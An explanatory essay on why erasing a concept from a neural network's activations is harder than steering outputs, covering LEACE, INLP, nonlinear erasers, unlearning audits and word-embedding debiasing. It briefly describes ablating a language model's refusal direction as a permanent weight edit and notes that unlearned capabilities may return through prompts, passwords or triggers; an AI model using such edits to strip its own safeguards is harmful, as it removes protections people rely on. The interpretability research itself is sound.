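# Why erasing a concept from a neural network is harder than steering its outputs

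## What it means to erase a concept and to steer an output

Concept erasure and activation steering both change a trained neural network's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes between input and output. Erasure aims to remove a concept from those numbers, such as a person's gender in a system that guesses professions from biographies. Steering aims to push the output toward or away from a concept, such as a friendlier tone. The two methods often use the same direction in the network's internal space and differ only in whether they add or remove it.

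In published results, adding a direction often immediately changes what a language model writes, while removing a concept often leaves it readable elsewhere in the model, still affecting the model's behavior, or quick to return. This difference may come partly from neural networks themselves and partly from how researchers score the two operations, and it is hard to separate these causes until "erase" and "steer" are clearly defined.

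### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network works in stages called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, the *activation*, and the next layer starts from that list. Language models do this for every token (a word or a piece of one), and the list runs from several hundred numbers in small models to many thousands in large ones. Most of today's language models are transformers, whose layers add to the activation they receive and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the activation h after layer ℓ roughly as

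h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position by itself. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the *residual stream*. This matters for erasure because whatever one layer adds to the sum stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it, and several layers can add the same information in different forms.

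The same survey defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, such as "a dog" or the colour red. A single entry of the activation seldom matches one concept, because it often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for a *concept direction*, a vector along which inputs with the concept differ from inputs without it.

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the *difference in means*. Suppose the activation has only two numbers and the concept is politeness. Two polite sentences give (5, 5) and (5, 7), and two blunt ones give (0, 5) and (4, −1). The polite average is (5, 6) and the blunt average is (2, 2), so subtracting the blunt average from the polite one gives (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product v·h, here 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second,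 measures how much of the direction an activation h contains. It is 7 and 8.6 for the polite sentences, and 4 and 1.6 for the blunt ones.

A rule such as "polite if v·h exceeds 5.5" classifies all four correctly. A small classifier like this, trained on a network's activations without changing the network, is called a *probe*. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used linear probes to measure how separable the classes are at each layer. From here on, "probe" means a linear probe unless otherwise noted.

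### Adding a direction and projecting it out

*Additive steering* adds a multiple α of the direction while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

*Directional ablation* subtracts whatever amount of v the activation has:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The polite sentence is at (5, 5), and its amount of v is 7. Steering with α = 5 moves it to (8, 9) and raises that amount to 12. Ablation instead moves it to (0.8, −0.6) and reduces the amount to zero.

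Steering with a negative α shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes however much of v each activation contains. The two give the same result for the sentence at (5, 5), where subtracting 7v also lands on (0.8, −0.6). But subtracting 7v from the blunt sentence at (0, 5) gives (−4.2, −0.6), which has −3 of the direction, while ablation gives (−2.4, 1.8), which has none. After the subtraction, the two sentences are still 3 apart along v, and a probe with its cutoff lowered by 7 sorts all four sentences as well as before. A fixed shift loses no information, because anyone who knows α and v can undo it. Ablation maps many different activations onto one, so nobody can recover the amount removed from the edited activation alone.

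The subtraction may still stop the polite output, because the later layers still use their original cutoffs. So subtraction can completely change a network's behaviour without erasing the concept.

Adding the same multiple of v moves every activation the same distance along v, but it can change the angle to v a lot for one token and very little for another. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, score an activation by the cosine of this angle. Adding 5v raises the score of the blunt sentence at (4, −1) from 0.39 to 0.87 but barely changes the score of the polite sentence at (5, 5), which starts at 0.99.

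In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out that a component of zero, which ablation produces, does not necessarily mean the concept is absent. In the example, the blunt sentences average 2.8 along v, so zeroing the component makes every sentence "blunter" than any real one. Marshall et al. instead set the component to its average over inputs without the concept, which would move (5, 5) to (2.48, 1.64).

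Ablating v at one layer also doesn't stop a later layer from adding it back. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prevent this. If the stream has no component along v before a weight matrix W adds its output, then projecting v out afterwards is the same as replacing W with W − vvᵀW. Making that replacement in every matrix that adds to the stream turns the ablation into a permanent edit of the model that blocks v everywhere but doesn't block any other direction.

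### Three meanings of "erased"

Researchers use the word for at least three achievements, and a network can reach one without the others.

In the first sense, a concept is gone when no probe can find it. In the toy example, all four sentences lie on the line through (0.8, −0.6) after ablation, the polite ones at positions 1.0 and −0.2 and the blunt ones at −3.0 and 3.8. Both pairs average 0.4. When the averages coincide, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess, a property called *linear guardedness*. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) achieves this with the smallest possible affine edit. But the nonlinear rule "polite if within 2 of zero" still sorts all four sentences correctly, and linear guardedness does not rule it out. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) argue that stronger, nonlinear erasure methods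 have the same problem, since most come without a proof and leave it unclear whether the attribute is gone or just harder to recover.

Someone who cares about behaviour may instead want the network to stop *using* the concept. High probe accuracy is not evidence of use. Elazar and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Amnesic Probing* and proposed removing the property from the activations to test whether the network gets worse at its main task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a property must be extractable for the network to use it, but can be extractable without being used.

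Removing a concept to test whether a network needs it works only if the removal actually erases the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates. Let y be 1 or 0, and let the activation be h = (y, y). If a probe relies on the first coordinate, projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a newly trained one recovers y from the second coordinate with no loss. If the network's later layers take the first coordinate as input, performance collapses even though the activation still contains y. If they take the second, performance stays the same, and a careless experimenter concludes that the network never needed y.

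In principle, a strong enough guarantee in the first sense also provides the second. Belrose and colleagues note that if no classifier in some family beats a constant guess, the network cannot use the concept either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the network. Because a transformer's layers are nonlinear, a guarantee against linear classifiers at one layer does not by itself ensure that the network cannot use the concept.

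In the third sense, a concept is erased if nobody can bring it back later. This sense matters most for *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it lacked certain knowledge. Papers on unlearning apply different standards. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light further training can restore some of it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) applies that further training, with data about the erased concept and with unrelated data, and measures how soon the concept returns. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) requires that the knowledge be unrecoverable from both the outputs and the hidden activations, which combines the first sense with the third. None of these standards can guarantee that a concept will never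 return, since a network that learned something once can presumably learn it again from the same data, so it is more useful to test whether the network relearns the concept faster than a network without that history would learn it.

### What steering has to show

Steering has to pass a much easier test. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, score it by the share of responses that show the target behaviour and remain coherent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly describes the aim as changing the target behaviour with acceptable changes elsewhere. Neither criterion requires checking whether the steered activation still contains traces of the opposite behaviour, or whether a clever prompt could override the steering.

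Experimenters can also search for a steering setting that works. Wang and colleagues try a range of layers and coefficients on one set of prompts, then use the best setting on another set. This is legitimate, but it means that a steering claim needs only one success, since it is a claim that some vector, at some layer and strength, moves the output. An erasure claim in the first or third sense is that no probe of a given kind finds the concept, or that no prompt or short training run restores it, which a single counterexample can refute. This difference makes steering look easier before anyone has run an experiment.

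A fair comparison of erasing and steering must state its standard and apply it to both. Erasure can also be judged by the looser standard, which looks only at outputs. Wang and colleagues, for example, score ablation by the share of responses that no longer show the behaviour and remain coherent. An ablation can meet this standard even when a newly trained probe still detects the concept with full accuracy. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that, of the directions tested, the one that best discriminated the concept was the least effective to ablate, so how well a direction discriminates a concept is a poor guide to how well ablating it changes outputs.

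Steering can also be held to a stricter standard. Marshall and colleagues call a method "standardized" if a given setting produces the same degree of the behaviour whatever the prompt. Plain addition does not meet this standard because, as the arithmetic above suggests, the result depends on how much of the direction the prompt already supplied. Much of the steering that is usually considered successful would not meet it either.

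### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong form of the asymmetry claim is that erasure fails and steering works. Every clean erasure counts against it, and so does every concept that can't be steered.

In its weak form, the claim is that steering needs only one effective route from the activation to the output, while erasure must close all of them. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer steering for learning what a direction does. If a model spreads a concept over several carriers, ablating one leaves the others intact, so the experimenter underestimates the ablated carrier's role, whereas adding to one still brings out the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a behaviour need not be the model's only representation of it.

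The weak form is not quite a truism, as Jiang's doubled variable shows when we add a made-up output rule. Let h = (y, y) again, and let the output switch on when the two coordinates sum to more than 0.5. With y = 1 the sum is 2, so ablating one coordinate brings it to 1 and the output stays on. With y = 0, adding 1 to either coordinate switches the output on. This is the asymmetry, since changing one coordinate can switch the output on but not off. If the cutoff is 1.5 instead, ablating either copy switches the output off, and adding 1 to one copy does nothing. The redundancy is the same, but the asymmetry has reversed because the later computation now needs both copies.

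Steering still has one advantage, because the formula puts no upper limit on α. Adding 2 to one coordinate clears the higher cutoff. Ablation can't be scaled up this way, since it stops at its baseline. (With the lower cutoff, *subtracting* 2 from one coordinate, which is also steering, switches the output off but leaves y readable.) In a real model, α has a practical limit, because a large enough push makes the text incoherent.

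The weak form can be tested. If it is right, removal should succeed where the network depends on a single carrier of the concept or needs several carriers together, and steering should fail where no later part of the network responds to the direction at any strength that doesn't break the model.

Theorems can establish what a linear edit guarantees and against which probes. Experiments on trained representations test how much of a concept survives such edits in practice, and steering success rates that include failures test the other half of the strong form. The most direct comparison is to add and remove the same direction in the same model and measure both effects on the output. Studies that switch off parts of a network and observe the rest can test whether the spare routes of the weak form exist. Training experiments and audits of unlearned models examine the concept's return, and models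 whose training data never contained the knowledge provide a baseline for those audits.

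## Mathematical results: what linear erasure guarantees and what it leaves

For linear probes, one condition decides whether an edit has erased a concept. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class of inputs has the same mean activation. With X for the activation and Z for the concept's label, the condition is

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every class z

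An equivalent condition is Cov(X, Z) = 0, which means that no coordinate of the activation tends to rise or fall with the label. For a concept that is present (Z = 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (Z = 0), a line of algebra connects the two:

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, so the last bracket is the difference in means. Linear guardedness requires only that this vector be zero.

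### Why equal means are enough

The proof uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is never smaller than the function's value at the average. Training a probe minimises a loss L, such as squared error or cross-entropy, that is convex in the probe's output b + WX. Take all the inputs of one class. Their average loss is at least what the probe would incur if every activation in the class sat at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, the probe's output at that mean is the same for every class, so the lower bound is the loss of a constant guess. In symbols:

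E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)]

The inequality is Jensen's, applied within each class, and the equality holds because the means are equal.

The converse also has a short proof for a binary concept. A logistic probe that starts at the best constant guess gives every input the same probability p. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to its weights is then −Cov(X, Z). If the class means differ, this gradient isn't zero, so a small change in the weights gives a lower loss than the constant guess.

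"Better than a constant guess" here means a lower average loss, which is not the same as higher accuracy. Suppose that a coordinate is −1 three times in four and 3 otherwise when the concept is present, and that the signs are reversed when it is absent. Both means are zero, so a trained logistic probe outputs 50% for every input. Yet the rule "present if negative" is right three times in four. Its errors are less frequent than its correct answers but lie three times as far from zero, and a convex loss penalizes distant errors more heavily. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking inputs by the concept when the means are equal.

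### Deriving the smallest edit

Many edits equalise the means, including one that replaces every activation with zeros. Belrose and colleagues look for the affine edit r(x) = Px + b that changes activations least, measured by mean squared distance. Covariance is linear, so Cov(PX + b, Z) = P·Cov(X, Z), and the edit achieves guardedness exactly when P sends the difference in means to zero. Directional ablation along the difference in means therefore already qualifies. It is often not the smallest edit, which takes four steps:

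1. Centre: subtract the mean activation μ from x.
2. Whiten: multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The coordinates now have unit variance and no correlation with one another. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.)
3. Project: keep only the part of the whitened activation along u = W·Cov(X, Z), the direction that correlates with the concept.
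4. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and subtract the result from x.

Writing P_u for the projection onto u, the LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ P_u W (x − μ)

Whitening makes the edit optimal because directions in whitened space are uncorrelated exactly when they are perpendicular. If we rotate the whitened axes so that one lies along u, only that axis correlates with the concept. The eraser therefore has to remove it, and changing any other axis would only make the edit larger. This holds for each original coordinate separately, so the same eraser makes the smallest edit however the coordinates are weighted.

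For a binary concept the formula is easier to picture. With δ = μ₁ − μ₀, it becomes

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The edit always moves an activation along δ. How far it moves depends on the activation's component along a second direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which least-squares regression would use to predict the concept. When the two directions differ, the projection is *oblique*, meaning that it does not move points at right angles to the surface they land on.

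An example from *LEACE* shows how its method can change the data less than orthogonal projection does. The first coordinate is 1 or −1 at random, the label Z is independently 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. The classes differ in mean only along the second coordinate. Orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts the first coordinate from the second to get Z, then subtracts Z from the second coordinate. This leaves two copies of the first coordinate, and the mean squared change is 1.

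The same example shows why iterative null-space projection (INLP), an older method, removes more than it needs to. INLP trains a probe to predict the concept, projects out the probe's weight vector, and repeats until new probes fail. Here the best probe has weights (−1, 1), and projecting that vector out leaves a multiple of 2X₁ + Z. A new probe can still partly predict Z from this, so a second round deletes the only remaining dimension. INLP projects out the direction where the concept is easiest to read, but guardedness depends on removing δ.

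Oblique projections can lengthen an activation. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues edited every layer of some language models, activations grew until the outputs broke down. They fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices send δ to zero, so a weighted average of them does too.

### Two copies of a concept and one output

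Suppose a network writes a concept into two coordinates of the same activation, (3, 3) when it is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. The two cases are equally common, and each coordinate has independent noise of the same size. An output fires when the coordinates sum to more than 2. Leaving the noise aside, these are the sums after various edits:

| Edit | Sum, concept present | Sum, concept absent | Output |
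|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | Fires only when present |
| Add 4 to one coordinate | 10 | 4 | Fires for both |
| Set one coordinate to zero | 3 | 0 | Fires only when present |
| LEACE | 3 | 3 | Fires for both |
| Project out (1, 1) through the origin | 0 | 0 | Fires for neither |

As with Jiang's doubled variable, steering one coordinate turns the output on, but removing one does not turn it off. LEACE removes both copies at once. Because the noise is equal, LEACE is an ordinary projection around the overall mean, and it moves both class means to (1.5, 1.5). The two copies make up one difference in means, (3, 3), and a hundred linear copies would still make up one vector. LEACE therefore removes all the linear copies within a layer, however many there are, while an experimenter who removes only one at a time leaves the others able to turn the output on.

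After LEACE the output is stuck on, because the edit has made it insensitive to the concept without switching it off. LEACE fixes the sum at its average over the fitting data, which is 6p if the concept is present in a share p of those inputs. The output therefore stays on for every input if p is above one third, and off if p is below. Projecting through the origin switches the output off only because the concept happens to be absent there. Removing a behaviour therefore requires choosing the baseline as well as the direction, as Marshall and colleagues do.

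The example also formalizes the argument that steering needs only one route to the output, while erasure must block them all. Suppose an output fires when w·x > c. Adding αv changes w·x by α(w·v), so if w·v is nonzero, some positive or negative α will turn the output on. Almost every direction meets this condition, including one that covers only a single copy of the concept. After an edit with matrix P, the concept still changes the output's score by w·Pδ. Cutting this one output off from the concept requires w·Pδ = 0, and cutting off every linear output requires Pδ = 0. A rough guess at the direction is therefore enough for steering, because w·v only has to be nonzero, but not for erasure, because Pδ has to be exactly zero.

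Removing a slightly wrong direction can leave the concept fully readable. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the projection through the origin removes a direction 10 degrees away from δ, the distance between the class means falls from 4.24 to 0.74. That is still more than seven standard deviations, so a new probe separates the classes almost perfectly. The projection does stop the behaviour, because the sum for inputs with the concept falls from 6 to 0.18 and the output no longer fires.

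In this comparison, steering only has to move one output. If it were held to the same standard as erasure, so that no possible reader of the layer could distinguish a steered activation from a natural one, it would have to satisfy an equation too. Adding 4 to one coordinate would fail, because it gives (4, 0), which no ordinary input produces. The only fixed vector that would pass when added to a concept-free activation is (3, 3), which works because the noise is the same in both classes.

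### What equal means leave behind

A concept can change an activation without changing the activation's mean. Let a coordinate be 1 or −1 with equal chance when the concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing and no linear probe does better than a constant guess. But squaring the coordinate recovers the concept, giving 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Additive steering also does badly, because the difference in means is zero and no fixed shift moves both 1 and −1 to 0.

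An eraser can target variance directly. *MANCE* (2026) describes a variant that runs LEACE and then projects out the directions in which the two classes' covariances differ most, which in this example would delete the coordinate. Rescaling each class separately would delete less, but *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) shows that such an edit can add information about the label to the activations. If the data fill a cube, the edit turns each class into a differently shaped slanted box, and the shape reveals the class.

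Linear erasure can leave the classes with different variances, which a transformer's later layers can turn into different means. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one class and always 0 in the other, so both means are 0. One hidden unit can output x when x is positive, another can output −x when x is negative, and both output 0 otherwise. Their sum is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second. Once the layer adds this sum to the residual stream, the class means differ again and a linear probe can detect the concept. Erasing a concept at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden from linear probes at the next.

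Fitting an eraser for each layer of the unedited network and then switching them all on together may fail too, because each edit changes the activations that later erasers receive. Belrose and colleagues fit them in order. They edit the first layer's input, run the edited activations forward, and fit the next eraser on what arrives. Every edited point is then linearly guarded on the fitting data, although the layers in between can still compute with whatever nonlinear trace they receive. (Further training, in which a network may re-encode the concept, is outside the theorem altogether.)

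LEACE's guarantee holds only on the fitting data. LEACE estimates its means and covariances from a sample, and the class means of new inputs will differ slightly from those of the sample, or a great deal if the inputs are of a different kind. He and colleagues point out that a logistic probe trained on the fitting data must output a constant after LEACE. Its chance-level score is therefore true by construction, and an auditor can learn nothing from it about new data.

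They also show that a concept can stay readable inside subgroups of the fitting data. Say the concept is a chest tube visible on an X-ray, and the task is to diagnose a collapsed lung. Three quarters of patients with a tube have the diagnosis, against one quarter of those without. After erasure, suppose one coordinate has these averages:

| | With tube | Without tube |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 1 | 0 |
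| Not diagnosed | 3 | 2 |
| All patients | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The overall means are equal, as LEACE requires. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the mean is 1 higher for those with a tube, and a probe trained only on patients with that diagnosis can use the difference.

He and colleagues prove that an eraser cannot equalise the means with and without a tube both overall and within each diagnosis group unless it destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis. If the means are equal within each group, the overall means differ by β(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without the diagnosis, and β is the gap in diagnosis rates between images with and without a tube, one half in the example. The product is zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then no linear probe can read the diagnosis either. On real chest X-rays processed by three image models, the tube remained detectable within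 diagnosis groups after LEACE. An attack that ignored the diagnosis did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so a routine audit would have passed the erased data. Their alternative, which equalises means within each group, recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

### Classifiers built on erased activations

People often erase a concept such as gender in the hope that a classifier trained on the result, for professions say, will be blind to it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, ask when that hope is justified. They measure what a family V of classifiers can extract by how much seeing the activation lowers the best achievable cross-entropy:

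I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

An edit guards the concept to within ε if this quantity is below ε. Guardedness is called *log-linear* when V contains the logistic and softmax classifiers. If V is a limited family, predictions made from guarded activations can still leak information about the concept, because processing the activations can turn information that classifiers in V cannot extract into information they can.

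Ravfogel and colleagues prove that when the concept and the downstream classifier are both binary, the predicted label does not reveal the concept, provided V consists of linear classifiers whose confidence takes only two values. Composing two such classifiers gives another of the same kind, so if the concept could be predicted from the label, a classifier in V could already have predicted it from the activation.

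LEACE does not guarantee that the proviso about two-valued confidence holds. In the earlier example, where "present if negative" is right three times in four, the means are equal and a logistic probe fails. But a classifier that reports only 75% or 25% confidence beats a constant guess, so the theorem does not apply, and the binary label "negative" does carry the concept.

Leakage is worse with more than two labels. Suppose activations with the concept lie in the upper right or lower left quadrant of a plane, and activations without it lie in the other two. If the four quadrants are equally common and the distribution is symmetric, the mean activation is zero both with and without the concept. A softmax classifier with four labels and weight vectors along (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) assigns each activation to its quadrant, and a second classifier that sees only the label then recovers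 the concept without error. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data that linear boundaries can divide into regions with one value of the concept each, showing that some softmax classifier's labels reveal nearly the full bit of information about the concept.

A language model also ends in a softmax, with one label for every token in its vocabulary. The scores are linear in the activation, so linear erasure makes each token's average score the same with and without the concept. Which token scores highest can still depend on the concept, although earlier work had argued that this last step could not recover a linearly erased concept because the step is linear.

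Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear eraser to remove gender from biographies encoded by the language model BERT, then trained classifiers to leak it. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender almost completely. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way to tell two professions apart leaked far less. The multiclass theorem describes what a later stage could do with erased activations, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network does it.

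### Steering by projection is a form of erasure

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that what it calls steering in erasure mode is the same as LEACE when the activations are standardised, with zero mean, unit variance and no correlations. The centring and whitening steps in the LEACE formula then have no effect, so the formula reduces to x − (s·x)s, where x is the activation and s is the difference in means scaled to length 1.

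This operation is directional ablation, so the result does not cover additive steering, whose fixed shift leaves Cov(X, Z) unchanged at any strength.

Doubling the projection gives a third operation, which Gaintseva and colleagues call LEACE-Switch. It reverses the sign of the covariance. In the two-coordinate example it exchanges (3, 3) and (0, 0), so the output fires exactly when the concept is absent. All of these edits belong to one family:

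r_k(x) = x − k · W⁻¹ P_u W (x − μ)

The edit multiplies the covariance by 1 − k. A k of 1 erases the concept, a k of 2 switches it, and a negative k strengthens it.

Erasure and steering can be seen as settings of the same formula rather than opposed methods. Erasure needs a more precise setting, because the information disappears only at k = 1, while the output changes smoothly with k. For every other k the edit is invertible, so a retrained probe reads the concept as well as it did before. At k = 0.9, for instance, a tenth of the signal remains, but the noise along that direction also shrinks to a tenth. In the two-coordinate example the sums are then 3.3 and 2.7, so the output fires for both classes and no longer responds to the concept, though a new probe would still find it.

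### Erasing against every reader

To prevent every possible classifier from detecting a concept, an edit has to make the whole distribution of activations the same with and without the concept. Matching a few more statistics, such as the variance, is not enough. For example, suppose a coordinate x is 1 or −1 with equal probability when the concept is present. When the concept is absent, x is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither x nor x² differs on average. But (x² − 1)² is always 0 when the concept is present and always 1 when it is absent, so a classifier that computes it can detect the concept perfectly.

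*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) raises this objection against kernel erasers, which map activations into a space of nonlinear features and erase linearly there. This prevents a linear function of those features from recovering the concept, but a nonlinear function of them still can. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to minimise a dependence measure that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when the activation and the concept are statistically independent. The problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator approaches it in many small steps.

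Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can prevent every nonlinear function from recovering a concept without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that some nonlinear methods have a further weakness because they learn invertible functions, which come close to destroying information only after optimisation.

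Replacing every activation with a constant erases the concept along with all other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much other information can survive perfect erasure, for data with finitely many possible activations, none of which occurs in both classes. The erased activation can keep at most H(X | Z) bits, the information left in the activation X once the concept Z is known.

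An eraser can reach this bound in a simple case. Suppose activations a₁ and a₂ occur with the concept and b₁ and b₂ occur without it, all equally often. Merging a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ removes the concept but keeps the subscript, so one of the two bits of information survives. If a₁ instead made up nine tenths of the activations with the concept, while b₁ still made up half of those without it, the merged activations would still reveal something about the concept, because their frequencies would depend on whether it was present. A perfect eraser would then have to assign some activations at random, which loses more information.

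An optimal eraser of this kind can also be used for steering. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes it as two one-to-one maps, f₁ for activations with the concept and f₀ for those without, that produce the same distribution. Applying f₀ and then the inverse of f₁ turns an activation without the concept into one with it. In the two-coordinate example, f₁ subtracts 1.5 from each coordinate and f₀ adds 1.5. The two classes then coincide and keep all their noise, whereas LEACE would have removed the noise along (1, 1). Steering with these maps adds (3, 3), the difference in means, so it is the same as ordinary additive steering.

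This eraser must detect the concept before removing it, in order to choose which map to apply. Saillenfest assumes a perfect detector for the theory. In practice, the detector sends some activations through the wrong map, and those errors limit how complete the erasure can be.

Simai and colleagues (October 2026) reach a similar result with a pair of networks. They assume that each activation is a one-to-one function of the concept C and of everything else, U, and that C and U are independent. An encoder produces the erased activation, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the erased activation and the concept's label. If the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the erased activation is independent of the concept, then the erased activation keeps everything in U, and no method can recover the concept from it. Giving the decoder a different label then produces exactly the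 activation that the same U would have with that concept value, so ideal erasure also provides exact steering.

The steering half also assumes that relabelling the values of U changes its distribution. The four-activation example violates this assumption because U is the subscript, which is 1 or 2 with equal chance, so swapping the two values leaves the distribution unchanged. An eraser could just as well merge a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁. It would erase perfectly and allow perfect rebuilding, but steering b₁ toward the concept would give a₂, which changes the subscript too. Perfect erasure does not determine which activations are counterparts, so in this case erasing is easier than exact steering.

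These theorems apply to networks that meet the ideal conditions, which training does not guarantee. In experiments with short biographies, Simai and colleagues measured how well new classifiers predicted gender, which the method was meant to erase, and profession, which it was meant to keep. They put chance accuracy for gender at about 56% on BERT.

| Model supplying the activations | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator at similar leakage |
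|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The loss from nonlinear erasure therefore depends heavily on the method, and much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. Steering also fell short of the ideal. Replacing the model's activation with the decoder's output at every token would have let small reconstruction errors accumulate during text generation, so Simai and colleagues kept the original activation and added the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two labels.

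A transformer can retain a concept even when each token's representation is independent of it, because attention combines tokens. For example, one token might carry a random bit, and another the same bit if the concept is present and the opposite bit if it is absent. Each token alone is independent of the concept, so an eraser that treats tokens separately has nothing to remove. A later layer can still recover the concept exactly by comparing the two bits.

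## Erasure experiments on trained representations

The first erasure experiments edited *word embeddings*, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Embeddings learned from news or web text tend to put "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he", and researchers wanted to remove that association without losing the other information in the vector.

### Early work: gender in word embeddings

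In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction from ten word pairs such as "he" and "she". They then applied directional ablation, setting every gender-neutral word's component along that direction to zero. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in the last coordinate, so that users could drop it. Both methods did well on the measure they were designed to reduce, the size of a word's component along the gender direction.

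Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender could still be recovered from the debiased embeddings by other means. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. An unsupervised clustering algorithm split these 1,000 words into two groups, which matched gender for 92.5% of the words in Bolukbasi's embeddings and 85.6% in Zhao's, compared with 99.9% and 100% without debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy in Bolukbasi's embeddings and 96.5% in Zhao's.

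Debiasing word embeddings left information about gender in the distances between words. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because changing one component barely changes the distance between two words. In Bolukbasi's debiased embeddings, the share of male-biased words among a word's nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.69 with the word's original bias, compared with 0.74 before debiasing.

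This result shows that removing the direction left much of the linear signal in place, although people often cite it as evidence that linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces. The clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two groups with a flat boundary, so a linear rule was enough to sort most of the words. The removed direction was computed from ten pairs and did not match the difference in means between thousands of male-biased and female-biased words.

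Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore learned the directions from data. Their method, INLP, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier with weight vector w to predict the concept.
2. Project w out of every vector x, replacing x with x − (w·x)w/‖w‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. Its weight vector comes out perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
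4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Combine the projections into one matrix. For a two-valued concept, n rounds remove n directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on embeddings of 15,000 gender-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. INLP had removed only the gender information that a linear classifier could use, which was all the researchers had set out to do.

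### What the number of INLP rounds means

*Null It Out* also concludes from the number of rounds INLP needs that the gender subspace is spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. Later work has used similar counts as evidence that networks store concepts redundantly. If each round removed a separate copy of gender, 35 rounds would mean 35 copies, which would explain why erasure is hard.

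In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a single projection to remove only the difference in means. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed words' nearest neighbours less. They also found that most of INLP's effects came after it had hidden gender from linear classifiers. The single-projection result fits the theorem behind LEACE, which shows that removing one direction is always enough to hide a two-valued concept from linear classifiers.

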